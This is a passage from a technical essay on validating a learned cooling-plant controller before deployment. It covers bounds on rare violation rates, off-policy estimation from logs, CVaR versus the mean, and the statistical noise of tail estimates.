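The same calculation gives a quick bound for any clean record. When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. So after $n$ clean runs, the 95% upper bound is roughly

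$$p \le \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. The 2,000 clean hours in Zhan and colleagues' data centre give a bound of 3/2,000, or 0.0015 violations per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the record is consistent with up to 13 violations a year.

That figure wrongly assumes that the hours are independent and alike. A failed chiller or a heatwave affects many hours in a row, and the record may miss a whole season because 2,000 hours is less than a quarter of a year. If conditions change weekly rather than hourly, the record amounts to about 12 independent weeks. The upper bound is then 22% of weeks, or about 12 weeks a year with a violation, and every day in those weeks could have one.

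The rule also gives the trial length needed for a given target. An operator who wants to show a rate below one violation per ten years needs 30 years of operation without a violation.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test record. For an observer who begins with no information about the rate, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ clean hours is

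$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t} .$$

With $t = t_0$, the chance is one half. After 2,000 clean hours, such an observer should give a 50% chance that the next 2,000 will also be clean, and about a 19% chance that the next year will be. A more confident forecast requires evidence from outside the test, such as knowledge of the plant's physics or experience with similar controllers. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours must already believe in that figure before the test starts.

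Littlewood and Strigini also explain that an update weakens earlier evidence because a repair can introduce a new fault. The repaired program has to run for a long time again to regain the same confidence. Retraining a neural network is a harder case than repairing a line of code, because it can change the controller's action in every state.

### Limits on proving very low rates

Engineers faced this problem long before learned controllers, in software for aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini list several targets from that period. Civil aircraft systems had to have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, and a processor for urban trains had to have a failure probability below $10^{-12}$ per hour. The aircraft target is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure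 over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the test time for a system with a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help much, because the remaining faults are the rare ones. In their example, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

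A cooling plant doesn't need rates this low. One overheated day in ten years is about $10^{-5}$ per hour, which Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability ($10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$ per hour). The data centre's 2,000 hours without a violation give an upper bound of 0.0015 per hour, which is still in their low-reliability band. That bound is more than a hundred times too high to show that the controller causes at most one violation in ten years, but the data don't suggest that the controller is unsafe.

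Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. A cooling controller, with only 288 decisions a day, is such a system. If a simulator runs a day in one second, 299 days take about five minutes. The test bounds the violation rate only in the simulator, and any error in how often simulated chillers or sensors fail carries over into that bound.

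The other solution is to design the plant so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred safety analyses from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose a trial shows that a cooling policy needs its interlock at most 13 times a year, and the interlock fails on one demand in 10,000. If those failures are independent of the policy's mistakes, the hall overheats at most once in about 770 years on average. This claim is much easier to support by testing than the same claim about the policy alone, because demands on the interlock happen often enough to count.

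The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A policy and an interlock that share a sensor will also fail together more often than independence would predict.

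According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at its most demanding safety level. The standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

### Estimating the rate from logs

The tests above require the candidate to run. To estimate its violation rate from the running policy's log, the analyst can turn the rate into an average. Let each day end at its first violation, with a cost $c_t$ of 1 at that step and 0 at every other step. A day then costs 1 if it breaks the limit and 0 if it doesn't, so

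$$p = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{288} c_t\Big].$$

Ending the day at the first hot reading makes the violation rate an expected total cost, so any off-policy estimator of the mean can estimate it. Otherwise, a day with three hot readings would have a total cost of 3, and the sum would count hot readings instead of bad days.

Importance weighting is one such estimator. In the earlier fan example, each economy day has a weight of 3. Suppose a log of 1,000 days contains two violations, both on economy days. The running policy's observed rate is 0.2%, and the estimate for the candidate is (2 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.6%. When a controller makes many decisions a day, the weight for a day with a violation only needs to include decisions up to the first violation, because later decisions can't change the fact that one occurred.

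A gate needs an upper bound as well as an estimate. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use a bound that applies here. If $\hat p$ is the estimate, $V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and $b$ is the largest value an outcome can take, the upper bound is

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

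In the fan example, $b$ is 3 and δ is 5%. The three terms are 0.60%, 1.15% and 2.58%, which add up to about 4.3%, so the candidate fails a 1% limit even though its estimate is below 1%. Even with no violations, the last term would stay above 1% until the log covered about seven years. This example has one decision a day, and the estimate is far noisier for a controller that makes 288 a day.

In their work on search ranking and text classification, Jagerman and colleagues deploy a new policy only when the lower bound on its average reward is at least the upper bound for the current policy. The equivalent rule for violations would require the candidate's upper bound to be below the current policy's lower bound. If the current policy has no logged violations, its lower bound is zero, so no candidate could replace it. Comparing the candidate's upper bound with a fixed tolerable rate avoids this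 problem.

### An early example of certifying limits from logs

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) treats checking whether a new policy meets its limits as an off-policy evaluation problem. One of its tests uses FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses an 8-by-8 grid of ice with holes in it. An episode ends when the player reaches the goal or falls into a hole, and a fall has a cost of 1. The average cost is therefore the probability of falling, as in the construction above.

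In one experiment, researchers logged 5,000 episodes under a deliberately imperfect policy and limited the rate of falls to 10%, about three quarters of that policy's rate. Their algorithm learned a new policy from the log, estimated how often it would fall, and adjusted the penalty for falling until the estimate was within the limit. When they ran the learned policies, the rate of falls stayed within the limit, and the final policy was also much better at reaching the goal than the original policy.

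Their estimator, fitted Q evaluation, avoids multiplying hundreds of probability ratios. For a cooling plant, it would estimate the probability that the hall overheats before midnight, given the current readings and action and assuming the candidate makes all later decisions. Each logged step is a training example whose target is 1 if the next reading breaks the limit. Otherwise, the target is the model's current estimate for the next reading and the action the candidate would take there. Repeating the fit carries information about a violation back to the decisions that led to it.

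One difficulty in using this as a gate is that Le and colleagues discount later costs, which is common in reinforcement learning but distorts a violation rate. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a violation at 5 p.m. would count as only 0.13 of a violation. An operator should leave out the discount, which is possible because a day has a fixed length, and include the time of day among the readings.

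The more serious problem is that the estimate has no usable confidence bound. Le and colleagues prove a bound on its error, but that bound depends partly on how well the chosen type of model can represent the true probabilities, which they note cannot be estimated in general. They certify a candidate if its estimate is below the permitted limit, which is a weaker check than the Seldonian test. If the log contains no violations and the model starts at zero, every target is zero, so the candidate appears perfectly safe whatever it does.

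### How the limit and the unit affect the rate

Critics can object that a violation rate depends on choices that have little to do with safety, such as small changes in the limit, which can change the rate a great deal. Suppose the daily maximum temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 23.5 °C and a standard deviation of 0.6 °C. It exceeds 24.5 °C on 4.8% of days, 25 °C on 0.6%, and 25.5 °C on 0.04%. If the tolerable rate is 1%, the same controller is acceptable with a limit of 25 °C but not with a limit of 24.5 °C.

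The time unit matters too, since the same share of hot readings can come from one bad day or many. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of flight controls, where a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. A data centre should probably count violations per incident, since servers that shut down twice in one day cause two outages.

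A yearly average can also hide a bad season. A controller that overheats the hall on 4% of summer days and at no other time has a yearly rate of 1%. The air-mission paper reports the same problem in its simulations, where a method that met its limit on average had almost four times the allowed violation rate in one scenario. Setting a separate limit for each season solves this, but the operator then needs 299 days without a violation in every season, which takes more than three years.

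These objections show that the operator has to choose the limit and the unit carefully, but they apply to any safety requirement. A deeper problem is that the rate doesn't measure how severe the violations are. Suppose one controller lets the cold aisle reach 25.5 °C on 2% of days, but no higher, while another lets it reach 35 °C on 0.5% of days. A gate with a 25 °C limit and a tolerable rate of 1% would reject the mild controller and, given enough data, promote the dangerous one. The operator could add a limit for severe overheating, such as 32 °C on no more than 0.01% of days, but by the rule of three, showing that a candidate meets it would take about 30,000 days without a violation, or 82 years.

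## The case for testing conditional value-at-risk and the whole loss distribution

A gate can instead test conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst days, which depends on how severe the violations are. The mild controller lets the cold aisle reach 25.5 °C on 2% of days, and the dangerous one lets it reach 35 °C on 0.5% of days. If the peak is 24 °C on all other days, the 1% CVaR of peak temperature is 25.5 °C for the mild controller and 29.5 °C for the dangerous one, whose worst 1% of days are split evenly between 35 °C and 24 °C. A gate that limits this CVaR to 26 °C promotes the mild controller and blocks the dangerous one, whereas the violation-rate gate did the reverse.

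There is also a practical argument. An operator who estimates the whole loss distribution can read the mean, the violation rate and the CVaR at any α from that one estimate. Let $S(t)$ be the probability that a day's loss exceeds $t$. The violation rate is $S$ at the limit. In their 2021 paper, Huang and colleagues write many other risk measures as areas under a transformed version of the same curve, provided losses are never negative:

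$$\rho(L) = \int_0^\infty g\big(S(t)\big)\,dt .$$

The area is the mean when $g(s) = s$ and the CVaR when $g(s) = \min(s/\alpha, 1)$. It is the value-at-risk (VaR) when $g(s)$ is 1 for $s$ above $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. Controller B costs 90 on 99% of days and 500 on the rest, so its $S$ is 1 up to 90 and 0.01 from there to 500. Its mean is 90 + 410 × 0.01 = 94.1. For the 5% CVaR, $g$ turns the 0.01 into 0.2, so the area is 90 + 410 × 0.2 = 172. For the 5% VaR, $g$ turns the 0.01 into 0, so the area is 90.

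### Why VaR is not coherent

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath set out the best-known requirements for a risk measure in a 1999 paper, *Coherent Measures of Risk*. If one loss is smaller than another in every case, a coherent measure does not assign it more risk. Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk, and doubling every loss doubles the risk. The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity.

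VaR violates the last requirement. Suppose each of two independent halls loses 100 on 4% of days and nothing otherwise. The 5% VaR of each hall is zero, because losses occur on fewer than 5% of days. At least one hall has a loss on 7.8% of days, so the 5% VaR of the pair is 100. An operator who added up the halls' VaRs would therefore report zero risk. The 5% CVaR is 80 for each hall and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. Rockafellar and Uryasev gave this defect of VaR as one reason to manage portfolios by CVaR instead.

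Coherence matters most to an operator who sets a limit for each hall and wants those limits to bound the total. VaR's insensitivity to the largest losses matters more when deciding about one controller in one hall.

### Estimating the loss distribution from a log

Huang and colleagues and Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, arrived independently at the same way of estimating the distribution. Let $F(t) = 1 - S(t)$ be the probability that a day's loss is at most $t$. Each logged day contributes its importance weight if its loss is at most $t$, and nothing otherwise:

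$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{L_i \le t\} .$$

The estimate is right on average at every $t$, but for a particular log it can exceed 1, even though it estimates a probability. In the fan example, an economy day has a weight of 3 and a normal day has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the log has 75 normal days with a loss of 100 each and 25 economy days. The loss was 90 on 24 of the economy days and 500 on the other, when the hall overheated. Then $\hat F$ is 0.72 at a loss of 90 and 1.095 at a loss of 100.

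The simplest fix is to cap the curve at 1, but this can be dangerous for losses. Here the curve reaches 1 before the overheated day, so that day is left out of the estimate and the estimated 5% CVaR is 100.

The analyst can avoid this by counting from the top, estimating $S(t)$ directly by adding the weights of the days whose loss exceeds $t$. The overheated day then has a probability of 3%, and the 5% CVaR is (0.03 × 500 + 0.02 × 100) / 0.05 = 340. Dividing by the total weight of 112.5 instead of by 100 gives 313. Huang and colleagues (2022) explain that the two ways of counting have different errors at each end of the distribution. An estimate of a small upper tail should depend only on the weights of the few days in that tail.

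The next step is to turn an error band for the curve into an error band for each measure. Suppose losses lie between 0 and $D$, and the estimated curve is within ε of the true one everywhere. The error in the mean is then at most $D\varepsilon$, and the error in the CVaR is at most

$$\frac{D}{\alpha}\,\varepsilon .$$

The extra factor of 1/α is the steepest slope of $g$. (In the 2022 paper, the constant is $D/(1-\alpha)$ because α is the confidence level there.) VaR has no such constant because its $g$ jumps. If the true chance of overheating is close to α, a tiny error in the curve can move controller B's VaR from 90 to 500.

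These guarantees are very loose for a log of realistic length. For 1,000 days of the fan example and a 5% error probability, one of the 2021 paper's bounds gives ε ≈ 0.32. If a day's cost can't exceed 500, the error band for the 5% CVaR is about 3,200 in either direction, which is too wide to be useful for a gate. The 2022 paper shows that no estimator can avoid the factor of 1/α in the worst case.

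Chandak and colleagues instead compute confidence intervals for $F$ at several chosen loss levels and join them into a band, using the fact that $F$ never decreases. The upper bound on CVaR is the largest CVaR of any distribution that fits inside the band. This bound can't exceed the largest possible loss, so it at least avoids impossible values like 3,200.

The bounds computed from one confidence band all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. This matters if the operator looks at the CVaR for several values of α before choosing which one to use. A gate with fixed limits on the mean, the violation rate and the CVaR doesn't need this property, because a candidate that breaks one of the limits can pass only if the bound for that limit is wrong, and each bound on its own is wrong with probability at most δ.

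In Chandak and colleagues' simulations, bounds on CVaR and variance needed more data than bounds on the median to become narrow. Bootstrap bounds, which come from recalculating the estimate on random resamples of the log, were much narrower but have no guaranteed error probability. In a simulated recommender system where users' interests drifted over 1,000 episodes, bounds that ignored the drift failed to contain the distribution for the next episode. The same problem arises if a cooling log ends in spring and the candidate controller goes into service in summer.

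### Adding a learned model

To avoid the noise of multiplying many importance weights, the analyst can learn a model of the plant from the log and calculate the candidate's loss distribution inside that model. Let $\bar F_h(t; s, a)$ be the model's probability that the loss from step $h$ to the end of the day is at most $t$, given readings $s$ and action $a$. The 2022 paper calculates it backwards from the end of the day:

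$$\bar F_h(t; s, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar F_{h+1}(t - c;\, s')\big] ,$$

where $c$ is the loss in this step and $s'$ is the next set of readings. If a step costs 2, the chance of spending at most 90 from here on is the chance of spending at most 88 after it. Averaging over the actions the candidate might take gives $\bar F_h(t; s)$, and averaging that over the logged starting conditions gives the estimate for the whole day. It has little random noise, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate, and collecting more days doesn't necessarily remove it.

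The doubly robust estimator uses the model as a starting point and corrects it with the log. For each logged day, the analyst works backwards through

$$\hat F_h(t) = \bar F_h(t; s_h) + w_h\Big[\hat F_{h+1}(t - c_h) - \bar F_h(t; s_h, a_h)\Big] ,$$

where $w_h$ is the probability ratio for the single action at step $h$. The bracket is the gap between the estimate for the rest of the logged day and the model's prediction for the logged action. If the model is good, the gaps are small and large weights have little to multiply. The name comes from the case where the analyst also has to estimate the running policy's action probabilities. The estimate then converges to the right answer if either those probabilities or the model is right.

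The formula is easy to apply to the fan log because there is only one decision a day. Suppose the hall overheats on 1% of economy days and never on normal days, and the model's estimates of both rates are exactly right.

| Quantity for the candidate | True value | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a day costs 90 or less | 59.4% | 72% | 57.2% |
| Chance that a day costs more than 100 | 0.6% | 3% | 2.85% |

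The model removes most of the error in the middle of the distribution but almost none in the tail. The error in the middle came mainly from the running policy choosing economy more often than usual, which the model can correct. The error in the tail came from one overheated day among 25, when the expected number was 0.25. According to the 2022 paper, the doubly robust method in general reduces the noise from random actions but not the noise from random outcomes. Rare failures are mostly random outcomes, so an operator shouldn't expect a good model to make up for a short log.

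If none of the 25 economy days had overheated, the same formula would give a −0.15% chance of a day costing more than 100. Doubly robust curves can also fall where they should rise. Huang and colleagues repair them by replacing each value of $\hat F$ with the highest value so far and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. For losses, filling in a dip this way lowers the estimated chance of a bad day. An operator can avoid that by repairing $\hat S$ instead, working down from the largest loss, so that filling in a dip raises the estimated chance.

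### Experiments with distribution estimates

The 2021 experiments used standard classification data. The task in PageBlocks is to classify parts of a scanned page, and in OptDigits it is to recognise handwritten digits. A policy chooses a label and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The logging policy followed the candidate 10% of the time and otherwise chose a label at random.

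On PageBlocks, the doubly robust estimator matched the weighted estimators' error with about a tenth of the data. On OptDigits, the learned model was poor at first, and the doubly robust estimator did worse than weighting until the log had about 1,000 examples. When the model was used alone, its largest error anywhere on the curve was fairly small, but its risk estimates were bad because its errors fell in the parts of the curve that determine risk. These tests are weak evidence about tails because they have only two possible outcomes, so the success rate determines the whole distribution.

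The 2022 experiments are closer to control problems. In Cliffwalk, a player crosses a 4-by-12 grid next to a cliff. Each move carries a penalty of 1, a fall carries a penalty of 100, and every step has a 5% chance of a slip towards the cliff. The other test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with six possible insulin doses and a larger penalty for low blood sugar than for high. Each trajectory could last 200 steps, and the logging policy again mixed the candidate's actions with random ones.

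The doubly robust estimators beat the weighted ones in both environments, although the model alone was sometimes best when data were very scarce. The model estimated the lower tail of the distribution well but the upper tail poorly. In Cliffwalk, where the outcomes are costs, the upper tail contains the falls. A gate that relied on the model could therefore get the mean and the typical outcome about right and still misjudge the risk of a very bad one.

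In Cliffwalk, counting from the top gave far better CVaR estimates than counting from the bottom, as the fan example would suggest. But these CVaRs covered the worst 25% of runs, which is much easier to estimate than the worst 1% or 5%. The random actions also put mistakes in the log that no plant operator would make on purpose.

### Later estimators and the READY rule

Recent work has mostly tried to learn the loss distribution without multiplying hundreds of weights. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) extends fitted Q evaluation from the mean to the whole distribution. It also allows a loss with several components, so an operator could estimate energy use and overheating together.

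In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to predict every quantile of the return. They show that estimating the full distribution takes no larger a sample than conventional methods need to estimate the mean alone. This supports estimating the whole distribution, but it doesn't make estimates of the far tail as accurate as estimates of the mean, because CVaR magnifies errors in the estimated distribution.

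*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) constructs an interval that should contain the candidate's return with a chosen probability. It fits a model to part of the log and uses the rest, reweighted towards the candidate, to set the interval's width. The lower end of the interval is closer to VaR than to CVaR, because it limits how often the return falls below it but not how far.

An estimate still needs a decision rule. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose one for AI agents that do office work, with CVaR as an optional test for workflows in which some failures are much worse than others:

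1. Before looking at the test results, fix the loss function, the tail fraction, the highest tolerable CVaR and the confidence level.
2. Freeze the candidate and evaluate it on cases that played no part in choosing it.
3. Resample those cases many times, calculate the CVaR of each resample, and take a high percentile of the results as the upper bound.
4. Accept the candidate only if this bound is within the tolerance.

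If the data are too few for a precise bound, the verdict is "insufficient evidence", and the evaluator is not allowed to relax the tolerance. The paper's α is a confidence level, so its 0.99 corresponds to the 1% tail here. When cases come in related groups, the evaluator resamples whole groups, which for a cooling plant would probably be whole weeks.

The team's case study, on auditing medical records, tested reliability but not CVaR. It still shows why a point estimate isn't enough. One system had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, above the 76% target, but failed because its lower confidence bound was 72.5%.

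Like the Student's t bound, the resampling step fails when the test records no failures. If controller B happens to run for 100 days without overheating, every resample consists of days that cost 90, so the upper bound on CVaR is also 90 and B passes. Chatrath and colleagues recognise that tail estimates are weak when the test has few bad cases, and require the evaluator to report how many observations the tail contains. In their case study, each system had 375 test cases, so a 1% CVaR would have depended on about four of them.

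A safer bound has to allow for failures that didn't occur in the test. After 299 days that all cost 90, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a worse day is 1%. If the worst possible day costs 500, the 5% CVaR is at most 90 + 0.2 × 410 = 172. If it costs 5,000, the bound is 1,072. When the test records no violations, the CVaR bound therefore combines a bound on the violation rate with an assumption about the worst possible cost. Someone has to choose that cost, just as someone had to set the penalty when the gate tested the mean.

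### When CVaR adds nothing to the mean

A related objection applies even when the distribution is known exactly. If failures are rarer than the tail fraction, CVaR may contain no information that the mean doesn't. In controller B's case, the best 95% of days all cost 90 and contribute 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 to the mean. The worst 5% must contribute the rest, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{\text{mean} - 85.5}{0.05} .$$

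With a mean of 94.1, this gives 172 again. Any two candidates that cost 90 on a normal day and fail on less than 5% of days rank the same way on CVaR as on the mean.

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove a general version under the heading "Rare failures make CVaR a mean". They state it for returns. For losses, let $L_{\min}$ be the smallest possible loss. If the probability of a loss above $L_{\min}$ is less than α, then

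$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[L] - (1-\alpha)\,L_{\min}}{\alpha} .$$

Their experiments include a case close to this one. When language models rarely made mistakes on questions about financial reports, choosing where to sample by the effect on the mean worked at least as well as choosing by the effect on the tail.

CVaR can still disagree with the mean when normal days have different costs, as they do under controllers A and B. If a normal day costs $c$ and a failure with probability $p$ adds damage $d$, the mean is $c + pd$ and the CVaR is $c + pd/\alpha$. Testing the 5% CVaR is then the same as testing the mean with all damage counted 20 times. That weight may be sensibly cautious, but the operator sets it by choosing $\alpha$, perhaps without noticing.

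CVaR also can't separate frequency from severity in this range, because it depends only on the product $pd$. A candidate that adds damage of 410 on 1% of days has a 5% CVaR of 172, and so does one that adds 4,100 on 0.1% of days. Real plants don't satisfy the condition exactly, since energy costs vary from day to day. But four fifths of the days in B's worst 5% are still ordinary days, and in a real plant many of them would be hot days with high energy bills.

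A smaller α makes the difference between the two candidates obvious: at α = 0.1%, their CVaRs are 500 and 4,190. But the worst 0.1% of days amounts to about one day in three years, so a log may contain no such day.

Testing the violation rate and the severity together seems better for failures this rare. The operator could require violations on no more than 0.5% of days and an average cost of no more than 1,000 per violation. The first candidate fails the rate limit, and the second fails the severity limit. Severity is still hard to measure when there are hardly any violations, but engineers may be able to put an upper bound on it using the physics of the plant. For example, they can calculate how hot the hall would get before the servers shut themselves down.

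### Summed loss and peak temperature

The objection is much weaker if the loss is the day's peak temperature. The peak shows how close even a normal day came to failure, which can't be seen from a cost that jumps from 90 to 500. A candidate whose worst days reach 24.9 °C therefore has a higher CVaR than one whose worst days reach 24.2 °C, even if neither breaks the 25 °C limit. The operator also doesn't have to put a price on overheating.

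A CVaR limit on peak temperature is stricter than a violation-rate limit with the same temperature and percentage of days. If the average peak over the worst 1% of days is at or below 25 °C, then no more than 1% of days can exceed 25 °C. But a controller can meet the violation-rate limit and fail the CVaR limit. The earlier controller whose daily peaks were normally distributed around 23.5 °C exceeds 25 °C on only 0.6% of days, but its 1% CVaR is 25.1 °C.

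Summed overheating and peak temperature can rank days differently. A day spent half a degree above the limit for 24 hours totals 12 degree-hours, while a day with one hour at ten degrees above it totals 10. The first day is therefore worse under a CVaR of summed overheating, but the second is much worse under a CVaR of peak temperature. The peak is the better choice if a short spike can shut down servers, and the sum is better if the main concern is slow wear.

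The weighted estimator works for either, since it needs only one number per day. The model-based calculation needs a small change for the peak. Instead of subtracting each step's loss from $t$, it requires every reading to stay at or below $t$:

$$\bar F_h(t; s, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{T' \le t\}\,\bar F_{h+1}(t;\, s')\big] ,$$

where $T'$ is the next temperature. This is the violation-rate calculation repeated for every possible limit, so the operator doesn't have to settle on one limit before estimating the curve.

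Peak temperature has drawbacks too. Subadditivity, the main advantage of CVaR over VaR in finance, matters little here because nobody adds the temperatures of two halls. Averaging degrees can also hide damage. A tail split equally between days at 24 °C and days at 35 °C has the same CVaR as a tail of days all at 29.5 °C, but if servers shut down at 32 °C, only the first causes an outage. An operator who uses this CVaR should therefore also limit how often the hall reaches the shutdown temperature.

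## How much noisier tail estimates are than estimates of the mean

Suppose an operator runs a candidate for 400 days. Its daily cost averages 100 and varies by 10 (one standard deviation), and it overheats the hall on 1% of days. The measured average cost then has a standard error of 10/√400 = 0.5, which is 0.5% of the true value. To estimate the violation rate, the operator counts the overheated days and divides by $n$, the number of days. If the days are independent, the standard error is

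$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} ,$$

which is also about 0.5 here, this time in percentage points. But the rate itself is only 1%, so the error is about 50% of the true value. The operator expects four overheated days but could easily see two or six.

Whether a tail estimate is noisier than a mean therefore depends on how we measure the error. In absolute terms, rare events are the easiest to measure. Estimating a rate to within one percentage point takes 2,500 days if the rate is 50% and only 99 days if it is 1%. A gate, though, compares the rate with a limit that is also small, so an error of one percentage point is useless when the limit is 1%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses relative variance for the same reason, since an estimate's variance may shrink only because the quantity itself is shrinking. For a violation rate, the relative error is

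$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} .$$

| Quantity | Days for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| Mean cost of 100 with a spread of 10 | 1 |
| Violation rate of 1% | 9,900 (27 years) |
| Violation rate of 0.1% | 99,900 (274 years) |

Since $np$ is the expected number of violations, the relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{np}$. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 violations, however long they take to occur.

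The deployment decision doesn't always require that much precision. If the limit is 1% and the candidate's true rate is 0.2%, the standard error after 400 days is 0.22 percentage points, which is larger than the rate but only about a quarter of the gap to the limit. Candidates with true rates just below the limit are harder to judge.

### Bounding the rate from the mean and variance

An operator could avoid counting rare events by bounding their rate from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the loss, which ordinary days help to estimate. Cantelli's inequality, which gives the paper its name, holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

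$$\Pr(L \ge \mu + \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2} .$$

The earlier controller's daily peak temperature averages 23.5 °C with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C. The inequality limits its chance of reaching 25 °C to 13.8%, but the true chance is 0.6% if the peaks are normally distributed. No bound that uses only the mean and variance and holds for every distribution can be tighter. For the inequality to guarantee a chance below 1% with the same standard deviation, the average peak would have to be about 19 °C.

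The paper's experiments show the same tradeoff between noise and caution. As the permitted violation rate fell, the relative variance of estimates based on counts or CVaR rose, while that of the Cantelli estimate stayed flat. In a simulated walking task that allowed 2% of runs to exceed a battery budget, the Cantelli method exceeded it in 0.2% of runs and earned a reward of 81, while a method that counted violations exceeded it in 3% and earned 203. The Cantelli estimate also loses its advantage if the loss is zero on most days, as degree-hours of overheating would be.

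Assuming a normal distribution would give a much lower figure for the violation rate than Cantelli's inequality, but that figure can be far too low. In one of the paper's tasks, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. A normal distribution would put the violation rate near one in a billion, and the actual rate was about two million times higher. In another task, the limit was typically 5.0 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would put the rate near one in ten million, and the actual rate was about 30,000 times higher.

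### The variance of a CVaR estimate

CVaR is less noisy than a count for some losses and much noisier for others, because it depends on how bad the worst days are. Actuaries call it the conditional tail expectation (CTE). Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, developed a simple variance formula for large samples. In the notation used here, the large-sample variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L \mid L > \mathrm{VaR}) + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}-\mathrm{VaR})^2}{n\alpha} .$$

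The denominator is the expected number of days in the tail. The first term in the numerator is the spread of losses within the tail, and the second reflects chance variation in how many days fall in it.

The formula follows from writing CVaR as a minimum over a threshold $c$. Near the minimum, a small change in $c$ hardly changes the quantity being minimized, so an error in the estimated VaR hardly matters. The CVaR estimate therefore behaves like the VaR plus the average of $(L-\mathrm{VaR})^+/\alpha$. The excess $(L-\mathrm{VaR})^+$ is zero except on a fraction $\alpha$ of days, when it has mean $m = \mathrm{CVaR} - \mathrm{VaR}$ and some variance $v$. Its variance over all days is $\alpha(v+m^2) - \alpha^2m^2$. Dividing by $\alpha^2$ and by $n$ gives the formula.

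Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, prove that the result needs little beyond a finite variance in the tail and a distribution that is continuous and strictly increasing at the VaR. It holds even when the VaR estimate converges at an unusual rate.

Dividing this variance by the variance of the estimated mean shows how many times more days CVaR needs for the same absolute error:

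| Distribution of daily loss | 5% CVaR | 1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 21 |
| Exponential | 39 | 199 |
| Pareto with index 3 | 194 | 2,865 |

The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so large losses become rare much more slowly than under a normal distribution. With an index of 3, doubling a loss threshold makes exceeding it eight times less likely.

When daily costs are normally distributed, the worst days have similar costs, so even a few of them give a good estimate of the CVaR. For a normal cost with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the 1% CVaR is 126.7, and 400 days estimate it with a standard error of 2.3, or less than 2%. For the Pareto loss, the relative error of the CVaR estimate after 400 days is 33%, compared with 2.9% for the mean.

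Controller B, which costs 90 on 99% of days and 500 on the 1% when it overheats, is an extreme case. The formula's conditions fail because almost every day costs exactly the VaR, but the standard error can be calculated directly. If $\hat p$, the observed fraction of days with overheating, is below 5%, the estimated 5% CVaR is 90 + 410$\hat p$/0.05, so any error in $\hat p$ is multiplied by 8,200. After 400 days, the standard error is 41 for the CVaR and 2 for the mean. Compared with controller A, which costs 100 every day, B's mean is lower by 5.9, or 2.9 standard errors, and its CVaR is higher by 72, or 1.8 standard errors. So the 400 days give stronger evidence that B has a lower mean cost than that it has a higher CVaR.

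The operator doesn't know which row of the table applies. Manistre (2008), in *Summary of ERM paper*, warns that no general set of formulas is guaranteed to work in all circumstances. The formula fails if the loss has infinite variance, as a Pareto loss with an index of 2 or less does. Necir, Rassoul and Zitikis (2010), in *Estimating the Conditional Tail Expectation in the Case of Heavy-Tailed Losses*, describe this situation as frequent and propose an estimator based on extreme-value theory. A cooling plant's loss is bounded, so its variance is finite, but a short log may contain none of the days that make the variance large.

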